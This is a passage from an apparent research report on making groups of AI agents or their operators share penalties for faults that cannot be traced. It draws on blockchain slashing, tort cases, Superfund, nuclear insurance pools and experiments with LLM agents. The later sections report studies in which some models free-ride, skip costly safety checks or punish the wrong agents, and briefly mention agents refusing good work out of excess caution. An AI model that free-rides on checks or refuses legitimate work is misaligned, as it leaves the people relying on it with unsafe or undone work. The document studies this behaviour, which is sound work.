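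A penalty based on a record is therefore only as fair as the process that produces the record. The same danger would arise if one of the four operators kept the only log.

An attack with a low griefing factor can still be profitable. Buterin has also described discouragement attacks, in which the attacker accepts a loss to drive other validators away and then earns a larger share of the rewards. An operator that could force three competitors out of business might likewise think it worth paying 80.

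### Groups that share one penalty

The closest parallels to the four operators are small groups that perform a single job together and deposit money against its failure.

tBTC version 1, launched in 2020, let people use bitcoin on Ethereum. Three randomly selected signers jointly controlled the bitcoin from each deposit, and together they put up ether worth 150% of its value. All three had to sign before the bitcoin could move. If the signature did not arrive in time after the owner asked for the money back, the system could take the security of all three. One signer could therefore block the job and make two others pay, a griefing factor of 2. Version 2 uses groups of 100 signers, of whom any 51 are enough.

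Chainlink runs committees of independent operators, called oracles, that report outside information such as prices to blockchains. In the staking programme it expanded in late 2023, operators serving its main ether price feed could lose a fixed amount of their stake if the feed went too long without an update. The penalty applied regardless of which operators had failed to report, so an operator that had sent every price on time would lose as much as one that had sent none.

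Some Ethereum validators are run by several operators, who split the signing key so that, for example, any three of four can vote. Ethereum treats the group as one validator, so if two of the four operators are offline, the vote is missed and the penalty comes out of the shared stake. The operators may be able to tell from their own messages who was offline and settle the loss privately, outside the Ethereum protocol.

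These groups differ in how many members must fail before everyone pays, which changes both the risk and the incentive. Suppose each operator is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. A job that needs all three of its operators fails about 3% of the time. A job that needs any three of its four operators fails only about 0.06% of the time, because at least two would have to be offline at once.

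A spare member protects the group from accidents and from a lone saboteur, but it also makes free-riding more tempting. In the group of three, an operator that goes offline almost always causes a failure. In the group of four, it causes one only when another operator is offline too, which happens about 3% of the time. The fine would have to be about 33 times as large to give each operator the same reason to stay online. Groups with spare capacity therefore need some way to record individual absences, even those that do no immediate harm.

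| Rule | Who pays | Is it a group penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum and Tezos, conflicting votes | Validators with two conflicting signatures | No, but the amount depends on other offenders |
| Ethereum leak, lost stake | Validators whose votes are missing | No, but nobody has to prove fault |
| Ethereum leak, withheld rewards | Every voting validator | Yes |
| Polkadot's original offline rule | Validators that are offline | No, but the amount depends on how many are offline |
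| Tezos staking pool | Every depositor | No, because the culprit is known, but liability is shared |
| tBTC version 1, missing signature | All three signers | Yes |
| Chainlink price feed | Every staking operator on the committee | Yes |
| Jointly run Ethereum validator | Every operator with money in the shared stake | Yes, unless they trace the fault themselves |

The large blockchains thus take stake only from validators linked to a specific failure. They use true group penalties either for small amounts, such as lost rewards, or in small groups whose members signed up for one job. Most of these groups have a clear test of failure, such as a missing signature or a late price report. Judging whether a patient received suitable treatment would be much harder.

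### Splitting stake between identities

All these rules depend on knowing who the members are. On an open network, one person can appear as many validators (a Sybil attack). Ethereum's correlation penalty works well even then, because it depends on the total stake slashed and takes the same percentage from every slashed validator. Ten validators with 32 ETH apiece lose as much in total as one with 320 ETH.

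Splitting becomes profitable when a penalty takes only part of the offender's stake. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies this for restaking, in which validators use the same stake to guarantee several services at once. Suppose an attacker has 200 ETH and an attack requires 100. If the rule takes an offending identity's whole stake, the attack costs 200 ETH with one identity, but only 100 if the attacker first moves half of the money to a second identity that stays out of the attack.

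A designer could remove the advantage of keeping money out of the attack by taking only the amount the attack required. Chitra and colleagues' version of this rule subtracts the surplus from each attacker's stake and takes the rest. If an attacker uses 150 ETH in an attack that needs 100, the surplus is 50 and the attacker loses 100. But if the attacker splits the 150 ETH into three identities of 50 and uses all of them, the rule subtracts the full surplus of 50 from each identity's stake and takes nothing.

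Taking the same percentage from every attacking identity solves that problem, since three identities with stakes of 50 then lose as much in total as one with a stake of 150. However, when an attack involves several services, holding some stake back can become profitable again. Chitra and colleagues proved that no slashing rule can always prevent both strategies. A service can make some of these splits impossible by approving new operators before they join.

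A fixed fine of 80 per identity gives none of the four operators a reason to split into several identities, because an operator with two would pay twice. Deposits are more vulnerable, because an operator that must leave 100 at risk under each name can keep the rest of its money under another name and return as a newcomer if it loses the deposit. Checking who owns each operator would therefore protect the deposits and prevent the double charging described earlier.

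### When the offenders control the penalty

The argument for slashing depends on the size of the penalty. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), which introduced the finality rule that Ethereum later adopted, argued that designers could set the penalty far above what an attacker would normally earn. Looking for accomplices should then be too risky, since a validator that signs a conflicting block to see who follows will lose its stake if nobody does.

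Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, show how validators could look for accomplices without this risk. Validators first register their interest through a public program on the blockchain. They cannot be slashed for this, because registering is not a conflicting vote. After a deadline, the program checks whether the registered validators hold enough stake both to finalise conflicting blocks and to keep any transaction out of the record. If not, the plan is cancelled and nobody loses anything. If they do, they sign the conflicting blocks, exclude every transaction that would slash them, and withdraw their stake.

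In this model, joining the plan is a Nash equilibrium for any positive gain, however small compared with the stake. A larger penalty makes no difference because the attackers never pay it.

Rewards for reporting do not necessarily break up such a group. Chung and Liu-Zhang describe a scheme in which each member deposits money and loses it if anyone in the group is slashed. If the deposit is at least as large as the rewards a member could earn by reporting the others, the member cannot profit from betraying them. The members have in effect imposed a group penalty on themselves to protect the conspiracy. The protocol could not just punish validators for registering in the scheme, because they can register anonymously, and a rule that tried to identify them might slash honest validators.

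The attack is theoretical. It requires more stake than finalising conflicting blocks does, and the model leaves out the probable fall in the currency's value, which could cost the attackers far more than they gained. Slashing also remains useful against carelessness, since many slashed validators were running two copies of their software with the same key by mistake.

Chung and Liu-Zhang attribute the weakness to the fact that a slashing penalty takes effect only when the validators add it to the record, so a large enough group of offenders decides whether to punish itself. Ordinary collateral works because the bank can seize it without the borrower's cooperation. After such an attack, the remaining remedies would come from outside the protocol, either from users abandoning the attackers' chain or from a court.

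## How courts and industries make a group pay

Courts dealt with untraceable faults long before blockchains existed. Under tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury, victims normally have to prove that the defendant caused their harm. Three California decisions relaxed this requirement for victims who could not identify which member of a group had injured them.

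### Hunters, surgeons and drug makers

In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. When a bird flew up between them, Tice and Simonson both fired towards Summers from 75 yards away, though they could see him. One pellet struck his eye and another his lip. Both men used the same gauge of gun and size of shot, and the trial court could not establish who had hit the eye.

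In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired toward Summers, and one of them hit him. The Supreme Court of California decided that each hunter owed Summers for the whole loss unless that hunter could prove he had not caused it, because both might go free if Summers had to identify the one who hit him.

This is a group penalty, but a narrow one, because the victim must first show that every defendant was careless. It would not settle the earlier dispute over the allergy warning, because one of the two companies may have done nothing wrong.

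The same court went further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra had an operation for appendicitis and woke with a pain near his shoulder that developed into paralysis. A doctor who examined him attributed the injury to pressure or strain. Ybarra had been unconscious, so he could not say whether the surgeon, the anaesthetist, a nurse or someone else had injured him.

The Supreme Court of California relied on *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that treats an accident as evidence of negligence if accidents of that kind do not ordinarily happen without it. The court extended the doctrine to a whole team, requiring everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the instruments that might have hurt him, to explain their conduct. The judges accepted that a trial might clear some members of the team.

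According to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), the second trial ended in a judgment against all the defendants. Those who had attended Ybarra testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment. The threat of shared liability had not led anyone to identify a culprit, either because nobody knew what had happened or because those who knew kept quiet.

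A designer should be careful about applying this doctrine to AI agents, which often fail without anyone being negligent. If one of the four operators is careless in a tenth of all jobs and everyone is careful in the rest, then 100 jobs include 90 by careful teams and 10 by teams with a careless member. At the earlier failure rates of 2% for careful teams and 7% for the others, those jobs produce an average of 1.8 and 0.7 failures respectively. Only 28% of failures therefore involve carelessness, so a failure alone is poor evidence of negligence.

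The third victim, Judith Sindell, developed a tumour many years after her mother took DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and Sindell did not know which one had made her mother's pills. She sued eleven of them, and the appeal involved only five. The rule from the hunting case did not fit, because the company that made the pills might not have been among the defendants.

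In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court let Sindell proceed if she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug DES that her mother might have taken. Each defendant would then pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

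The court left "substantial" undefined. In 1985, the Supreme Court of California ruled that one company's 10% of national sales was not enough. Three years later, in another DES case, it confirmed that each company owes only its own share. If the companies in court sold 90% of the drug, the victim can therefore recover at most 90% of her loss.

| Case | What the victim must show | How a defendant escapes | What a liable defendant owes |
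|---|---|---|---|
| Summers | Every defendant was careless, and one of them caused the harm | By proving that it did not cause the harm | The whole loss |
| Ybarra | The injury suggests negligence, and each defendant had some control | By explaining its conduct convincingly | The whole loss, along with the others found liable |
| Sindell | The defendants sold a substantial share of an identical defective product | By proving that it could not have made the item | Its market share of the loss |

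Three of the seven judges in Sindell's case dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even when it had probably not caused the victim's injury. The majority replied that each company's payments would roughly match the harm done by its own pills. That match is plausible over many cases if every company's pills are equally dangerous.

AI agents that do the same job are rarely equally dangerous. Suppose three companies supply translation agents to one platform and handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the jobs. Nobody can trace the failures, but the largest company's agents fail half as often as the others'. That company causes 25 of every 75 failures, but under a market-share rule it pays for half of them, or 37.5. If it prevented one more failure that would have caused 200 in harm, it would save only 100, so the rule also encourages free-riding. The rule makes even less sense for a chain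 like the pharmacy's, where each company does a different job and there is no common market to divide.

### When one defendant cannot pay

The two hunters were jointly and severally liable, which means the victim could collect the whole loss from either of them. The court left them to divide the damages between themselves. A defendant that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others, which is called contribution.

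Suppose a court finds the four operators equally responsible for a harm of 200, and operator D has no money. The client chooses to collect from A. The result depends on who bears D's share of 50.

| Rule | Client receives | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its own share | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with A absorbing D's share | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
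| Joint and several, with D's share divided | 200 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 0 |

American states differ on which of these rules they apply, and many have limited joint and several liability. Solvent members can end up paying for far more than their own fault. If D had been 70% responsible and the others 10% each, A's own share would be 20, but it would pay 66.67 under the last rule. A would first have to pay the full 200, then wait for the others to reimburse it.

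D's insolvency slightly strengthens the other operators' incentive to be careful. An operator that expects to pay 66.67 after a failure saves 0.05 × 66.67 = 3.33 by being careful, compared with 2.5 under an equal split among four. Care costs 4, so the saving is still too small. If two operators were insolvent, the remaining two would pay 100 each and save 5, so both would be careful. The insolvent operators would have no financial reason to be careful in either case.

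Joint and several liability gives operators a reason to check whether their partners can pay. A company that signs a long-term contract can ask for accounts or proof of insurance. An operator whose partners are picked during the job has no time to do this, so it would have to rely on the platform to demand deposits.

### What happened under Superfund

Superfund, a 1980 American law on contaminated land, is a large-scale example of joint and several liability. The government can demand clean-up costs from a site's present owner, from those who owned or ran it at the time of the dumping, from companies that sent waste there, and from some of the hauliers that brought it. They can be liable even if they were not negligent, and for waste that they dumped legally before 1980. When nobody can separate the damage done by different companies, each can owe the whole cost. If some have gone bankrupt,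 the others may have to pay the missing shares.

A company that settles with the government is protected from the other companies' contribution claims. The settlement reduces what the others owe by only the amount paid. If the clean-up costs 200 and one of four companies settles for 30, the other three still owe 170 together. This gives companies a reason to settle early and cheaply.

Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz showed in *Multidefendant Settlements* (1994) that the effect of joint liability on settlement depends on how closely the defendants' chances at trial are linked. Suppose there are no legal costs and a client has a 50% chance of winning against each of two operators, which are jointly liable for 200.

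If both cases depend on the same question, the client wins against both operators or neither. A trial is then worth 100 to the client on average and costs each operator 50. If A settles for 50, the client can still claim 150 from B, and that claim is worth 75 on average. The client then expects 125 in total, and B expects to pay 75 instead of 50. Both operators therefore have a reason to settle.

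If the two cases are independent, the client has a 75% chance of beating at least one operator, so a trial is worth 150 to the client and costs each operator 75 on average. If A settles for 75, the remaining claim of 125 against B is worth 62.50. The client would then expect 137.50 in total, less than the 150 it would expect from a trial, so it would refuse.

If operators can escape liability for an untraceable fault by blaming one another, a client who loses against one may win against the other, which makes it costly to let either one settle. The rule from the hunting case prevents this by holding both operators liable when both were careless and neither can prove who caused the harm.

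In *Incentives to Settle under Joint and Several Liability* (2000), Howard Chang and Hilary Sigman used Superfund cases to test how joint and several liability affects settlement. They found that it did not discourage settlement and might even have encouraged it.

Even so, disputes were expensive. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), by Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon, found that insurers had spent 88% of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs. Much of that was spent on disputes with policyholders about whether old policies covered the clean-up. For the very large industrial companies in the study, the figure was 21%. Joint and several liability only partly caused these costs, because the law also applied to decades-old waste that insurers had never expected to pay for.

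A court can avoid some of these disputes by accepting a rough division. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2009, two railway companies owned 19% of a polluted site and had leased out that part for 45% of the time the business there operated. About two-thirds of the contamination came from chemicals that had spilled on their part. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then added half as much again to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted the resulting share of 9%. Operators of AI agents could similarly agree before a job on a formula for dividing liability, such as one based on how many steps each performed, although one step can cause a great deal of harm.

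Liability also gave developers a reason to leave former industrial sites empty and build on clean land, because a new owner could have to pay for old pollution. Banks feared that lending to a polluter could make them liable. Congress gave lenders more protection in 1996. In 2002, it added protection for buyers who investigate a site before buying it, and for many companies that had contributed only tiny amounts of waste. A small operator with a minor part in an AI chain might likewise refuse work that could make it liable for the whole loss.

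### Whether the group can control its members

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argues in *Collective Sanctions* (2003) that penalising a group can make sense even if nobody thinks the group as a whole is to blame. Its members may be better placed than an outsider to identify, monitor and control the person responsible, and the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to do so. Group lending and employers' liability for their employees rely on the same idea.

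This argument fits some of the defendants in Ybarra's case. The court noted that nurses and assisting doctors normally become the temporary servants of the surgeon in charge during an operation, so the surgeon can give them orders. The argument is a weaker fit for the special nurse who looked after Ybarra when he woke up, because she had no authority over what the surgeon had done.

Control also mattered to industry-wide liability, a theory the court considered in Sindell's case. An earlier federal case concerned 13 children injured by blasting caps in 12 separate accidents. The six defendants made up almost the entire American blasting cap industry and had delegated some of their safety work to a trade association. The federal court thought this could show that they jointly controlled the risk, so all of them might be liable for a cap that couldn't be traced to its maker.

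The Californian judges declined to extend this to DES. About 200 companies had made the drug, Sindell had not alleged that they shared safety work through an association, and the government had largely set the standards they followed. The companies could not control one another, and the court made each responsible only for its own market share. Levinson's argument would lead to roughly the same result, although the judges mainly wanted to compensate victims who could not identify the maker.

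Superfund goes against his argument. The 1980 law can make a company that sent waste to a site in 1960 pay to clean up what strangers dumped there. This can raise money for the clean-up, but it could not have prevented that pollution, because by 1980 it was too late for the company to supervise the dumping. At most, the law gives companies a reason to choose waste contractors more carefully in future.

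In the pharmacy chain, Levinson's argument supports some group penalties and counts against others. The pharmacy has some control over the prescribing company's mistakes because it can reject a suspicious prescription, but the prescribing company has no control over the drone that delivers the medicine. If a coordinating agent picks the other agents during a job, its operator has the most control, so charging that operator makes more sense than charging everyone equally.

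After a penalty is in place, members can also gain more control by creating an inspector. Industry pools can show whether they do.

### Pools for members that cannot pay

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plants insure the public in two layers. For the first layer, *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in August 2026, requires $500 million of cover for a large plant, which private insurers normally provide. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess by paying a retrospective premium after the accident. The limit is $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any one year.

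The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one that no longer operates. Together they could contribute about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the two layers of coverage at $15.5 billion combined. If that might not be enough, each owner may have to pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16.3 billion.

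For example, an accident that did $3 billion of harm would exhaust the first layer and leave $2.5 billion. Owners would owe about $26.3 million, slightly more than one year's limit, for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident. An owner with one reactor would bear only about 1% of the excess, compared with 25% when four operators split the harm equally. The second layer alone gives an owner little reason to be careful, although an accident would also threaten its plant and licence.

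Owners must show every year that they could pay the premium, for instance with a bond, a letter of credit or money in escrow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim its property as security for the debt and eventually suspend its licence. Victims may still have to wait, because an owner that owes the maximum can spread its payments over seven years.

The pool replaced public money. According to *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (2008), plants originally had to buy $60 million of insurance, and the government made another $500 million available. In 1975, Congress introduced the retrospective premium, at $5 million per reactor, because it thought the industry was mature enough to take over the government's share.

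State insurance guaranty associations work similarly. When an insurer fails, each state's association pays claims from the insurer's policyholders in that state up to a limit, commonly $300,000 for a property or liability claim. It then charges the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, usually up to about 2% of those premiums a year. If the association charges 1%, an insurer that collects $200 million in premiums there pays $2 million. Many states let insurers recover some of this through lower taxes or higher premiums, which gives them less reason to worry about whether other insurers will fail.

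Both pools deal with parties that cannot pay, not with faults that cannot be traced, since everyone knows which plant had the accident or which insurer went bankrupt. Price-Anderson comes closest to dealing with untraceable faults in how it treats suppliers. The plant's cover extends to anyone who is liable for the accident, so victims can collect from the same fund whichever company was at fault. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, a single law firm could represent the plant's operator, designer and builder. One policy for the whole pharmacy chain could likewise give its patients a single fund to collect from.

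Evidence from insurance suggests that a pool can make members less careful. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith compared insurers' investments before and after states created guaranty associations, and reported in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997) that shareholder-owned insurers had moved into riskier assets. Effective monitoring among members should have had the opposite effect. Charges based on premiums do not rise with the risks an insurer takes, and when an insurer fails, the others pay.

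### Whether nuclear operators came to police one another

Nuclear companies began to inspect each other. The congressional auditor GAO reported in 1991 that the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to Three Mile Island. *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reports that INPO reviews every American reactor about every two years and that some 13,000 experts have taken part, many of them from other power companies. The chief executives hear the criticism in person, and INPO can apply sanctions.

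Plants have also performed better. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report that American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. They also report no major accident after Three Mile Island, and they consider INPO a major factor in the improvement. But output measures reliability more directly than safety, and it was already rising before INPO existed. Government inspectors were also watching the same plants, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the companies policing themselves.

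The insurance pool is a doubtful explanation for why plant owners founded INPO after Three Mile Island. Some people credit it, including Devanney, who claims on his blog that the accident made owners realise Price-Anderson had turned them into one another's insurers. But the pool had existed since 1975, with an initial charge of only $5 million per reactor. The accident eventually cost insurers about $71 million, and the first layer of insurance then provided $140 million, so the other owners never had to contribute.

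Taylor and Wolak give a more convincing explanation. Other power stations can replace nuclear ones, so another serious accident could have turned the public and the government against every nuclear plant. One chief executive told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book about the industry, takes its title from this idea and calls the success of self-regulation surprising. Losing the whole industry was a far more frightening prospect than paying a premium of a few million dollars. Taylor and Wolak think banks lack this incentive because people regard finance as too essential to close down.

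A larger premium might still have some effect, since Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, found that higher retrospective premiums give owners more reason to install safety systems. But their finding is about how an owner runs its own reactor, not whether it checks anyone else's.

People in the industry mostly praise how INPO works. Claims Journal (2010) attributes its success to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private reviews, rather than to costly penalties. The chairman of one power company said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of his other generating units. The praise comes largely from people with an interest in defending self-regulation, though Ellis, a former head of INPO, also called it "not perfect and not sufficient".

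Few AI chains would have the conditions that INPO had. Ellis listed only 26 members, including every American nuclear utility. They ran similar plants, expected to stay in the business for decades, and let engineers from other companies inspect their work. An AI company would have to give comparable access to its models and logs, often to a direct competitor.

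## Whether a group penalty changes what AI agents do

The chief executives who met through INPO could remember last year's criticism, and each had a plant to lose. An AI agent, by contrast, owns nothing and may have no record of its previous job. The examples so far have avoided this problem by fining the operator and assuming that the operator then makes its agent more careful. A penalty can also reach an agent if somebody tells the agent about it while it works, or if a developer uses it as a training signal.

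### When the operator pays

An operator that expects to pay 80 after every failure can buy a better model, add a check or rewrite its agent's instructions. This works without the agent knowing about the fine, so it doesn't matter how the agent would respond to it.

The operator needs to know what to change, which is hard to work out when a fault can't be traced. The operator can still take precautions that help whatever the cause, such as checking all incoming work. If the fault lies in how the developer trained the model, the operator can only work around it or switch models.

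An operator can find out fairly quickly whether a change has helped, without waiting for real failures. It can give the agent the same few hundred jobs with known faults before and after the change, and compare how many faults the agent catches.

### Agents without memory or money

Deterrence normally works because a person expects a loss and acts differently to avoid it. Many AI agents begin each job with the same model and instructions, and keep no record of earlier jobs. If a platform fines such an agent, the operator pays, and the agent starts its next job exactly as it started the last one unless somebody mentions the fine in its instructions.

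*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, and treats sanctions partly as containment. The sanctions rise from warnings to limits on how often an agent can act, then to loss of privileges and finally a ban. The platform enforces the limits, so they work even on an agent that has no record of them. Suppose a careless agent handles 100 jobs a day and adds 10 units of expected harm to each. Limiting it to 10 jobs a day cuts the extra expected harm from 1,000 units a day to 100.

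Restrictions can also lead to repairs. At the higher levels, Johnson's platform notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it. If an agent's errors look random, which suggests a malfunction, the platform quarantines it for a limited time and gives its votes less weight. If the errors are consistently biased, which suggests an attack, the platform applies the normal sanctions. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never used the sanctions, so there is no evidence yet that any of this works.

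The need to stop a faulty agent is a weak reason to penalise its whole group. If one agent in a chain of four is at fault, suspending all four also stops three that were working properly. That may be reasonable for a few hours after a dangerous failure, while investigators look for the cause. Banning a single agent is too narrow, because its operator can start an identical copy under a new name. The restriction should therefore apply to the operator or, if the fault lies in the model, to every agent running that version.

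### Telling agents that everyone may lose

An agent may behave differently during a job if its instructions mention the penalty. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to the size of a shared loss. Six players each started with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and everyone could see what the others had contributed. If the pool held less than 120 units after the last round, all six lost everything they had kept with probability *p*, which they knew in advance.

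If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, or 40(1 − *p*) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above 0.5.

Huynh and colleagues ran this game with six copies of each of five models, at 11 levels of risk from 0% to 100%. Four of the models paid about 20 per player at every level of risk above zero. People are more sensitive to the risk. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

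Four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero, which cost them money and protected nobody. Caution might explain paying 20 to avoid a small risk, but it cannot explain paying when there is none. In some games, the researchers therefore added an instruction that only the player's own final payoff mattered. For games with the original instructions, the table gives the average amount each player paid, out of 40, and how often groups reached the target.

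| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, told to maximise own payoff | 10% risk, same instruction | 90% risk, same instruction | Groups reaching the target, original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 2% |
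| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 100% |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to what a penalty designer would want, paying little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high. It did this only after it was given the instruction about its own payoff. Several models could correctly identify which strategy paid better at a given risk but kept paying the same amount.

The models responded more to the other players than to the level of risk. When Huynh and colleagues placed one model at a time with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid. The level of risk explained at most 5%.

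Announcing a fine may therefore not change how agents behave. The threshold of 80 for the four operators assumes that someone weighs the fine against the cost of care. An agent that behaves the same at a risk of 10% and 90% may well behave the same at a fine of 20 and a fine of 200. Good behaviour under a fine is also weak evidence that the fine works, because most of these models cooperated without any threat. To learn whether the fine matters, a designer has to remove it and see what changes.

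Mentioning money may even do harm. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid its share, but it paid almost nothing when it was playing only for its own payoff. An operator that tells its agent to minimise costs could similarly discourage care that the agent would have taken without a financial incentive.

### Free-riding and punishment between agents

An older experiment suggested that models trained to reason at length would free-ride more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. The contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven were in the same group, each token an agent contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to that agent.

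Before paying, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one where members could reward or punish each other. Each token an agent spent on punishment took three from its target. The agents were not told what to aim for.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
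| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

None of the four models without extended reasoning free-rode, and Llama matched the human average of 18.3. The o1 models free-rode in more than half of their choices, and o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. All the models used rewards more than punishment, while people in the original experiment used punishment more.

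More reasoning does not always mean less cooperation. With o3-mini, the average contribution rose as the reasoning effort increased. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort also come from only one run each. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used a different game, in which agents shared a renewable resource and had to work out the payoffs themselves. Groups running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, kept a fast-growing resource alive longer than groups running any other model tested.

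It is also unclear whether punishment between members makes agents cooperate. It can greatly increase cooperation among people. In experiments with groups of four and ten rounds, people contributed an average of 3 out of 20 tokens in the last round when they could not punish one another, and about 15 when they could. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated this game with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and found that allowing punishment lowered the final contribution by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens.

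Part of the reason may be that the agents punished the wrong members. Three of the middle-sized models punished the highest contributors, sometimes from the first round, before there was anything to retaliate for. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, mostly punished low contributors, as a designer would want. This pattern changed with the wording of the instructions, and Teo's study is a working draft that covers one family of fairly small, older models. Its results are a reason to test whether agents can police each other, but they don't prove that agents can't.

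Two more favourable results depend on how the researchers set up the agents. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* that punishment reinforced cooperation among eight agents that split restaurant bills. But the instructions gave each agent a strategy, and one strategy was to order expensive meals until punished and cheap ones afterwards. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed faster after they switched punishment off, but that test used simple programs that followed formulas, not language models.

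### Paying to check another agent's work

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closest to the problem of free-riding on checks. Two agents must each choose between options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a check and giving up a reward for its own work. It can then post an anonymous warning.

In the most controlled version, an agent that checks gives up a reward of 0.35 and loses a further *k*. The check makes the team succeed, which is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a fixed share of that. With *k* = 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 in total by checking. Checking therefore benefits the team whatever the agent's share, but it benefits the agent only if that share is above 45%. Holmström's theory predicts that a self-interested agent will stop checking if its share is below that.

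Malenfant tested five models on 3,015 decisions each, varying the cost and the share. The table shows how often three of the models paid for the check when their own gain was slightly negative, zero or slightly positive.

| Model | Loses 0.05 by checking | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

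These models responded to incentives more precisely than most people would. The calculation for the four operators should therefore apply quite well to agents like these, including the result that an equal split fails.

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, paid for the check in 98% of the decisions where doing so cost it money, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. But in the full game, where both agents could choose, it checked in only 56% of episodes when the check was free, and never when *k* was 0.40. A model's willingness to check therefore depends on details of the situation as well as on the model.

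Malenfant's results probably differ from those of Huynh and colleagues for several reasons. Malenfant used mostly larger models, gave each an explicit private payoff and asked for a single decision. In the ten-round game, splitting the target equally was an obvious answer that required no calculation of risk.

### How far the games apply to deployed agents

In the games with several players, everyone could see what each member had contributed, so the cause of a failure was visible. These experiments therefore test shared losses but not untraceable faults. Malenfant's anonymous warnings come closer to testing untraceable faults, but they involved only two agents.

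The games also reduce care to a choice between labelled options with known prices, a choice that deployed agents seldom have. The AI Village agents that searched four days for an invented mailing list did not realise that they needed to check, and a larger fine would not have made them realise it. An agent can respond to a penalty by being more careful only if it knows how and has been skimping on care.

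Another difficulty is that models have read a great deal about public goods games and may repeat a known answer to a standard problem. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly for this reason. The models' behaviour also changed with the prompt. Grok 4.20 contributed about 40% less under one rewording of the collective-risk game.

A designer can get better evidence by testing the system that will run. The designer would plant faults in ordinary jobs and randomly vary whether the agents' instructions mention no penalty, a penalty for the agent at fault or a penalty for every agent. The designer would then count how often agents check, report a fault, or refuse good work out of excess caution. If a warning about a group penalty raised the share of faults caught from 50% to 70%, about 90 jobs with each wording would usually be enough to detect the increase.

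### Training agents on the team's result

A penalty applied in training can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no money and no memory of the job. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty is a low score, and its effect remains in the model after all records of the job are gone.

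The simplest way to score several agents that work together is to give each of them the team's score. This is like fining each of the four operators the full 200, except that nobody collects a surplus, because a score is not money. In principle, no agent then gains from free-riding.

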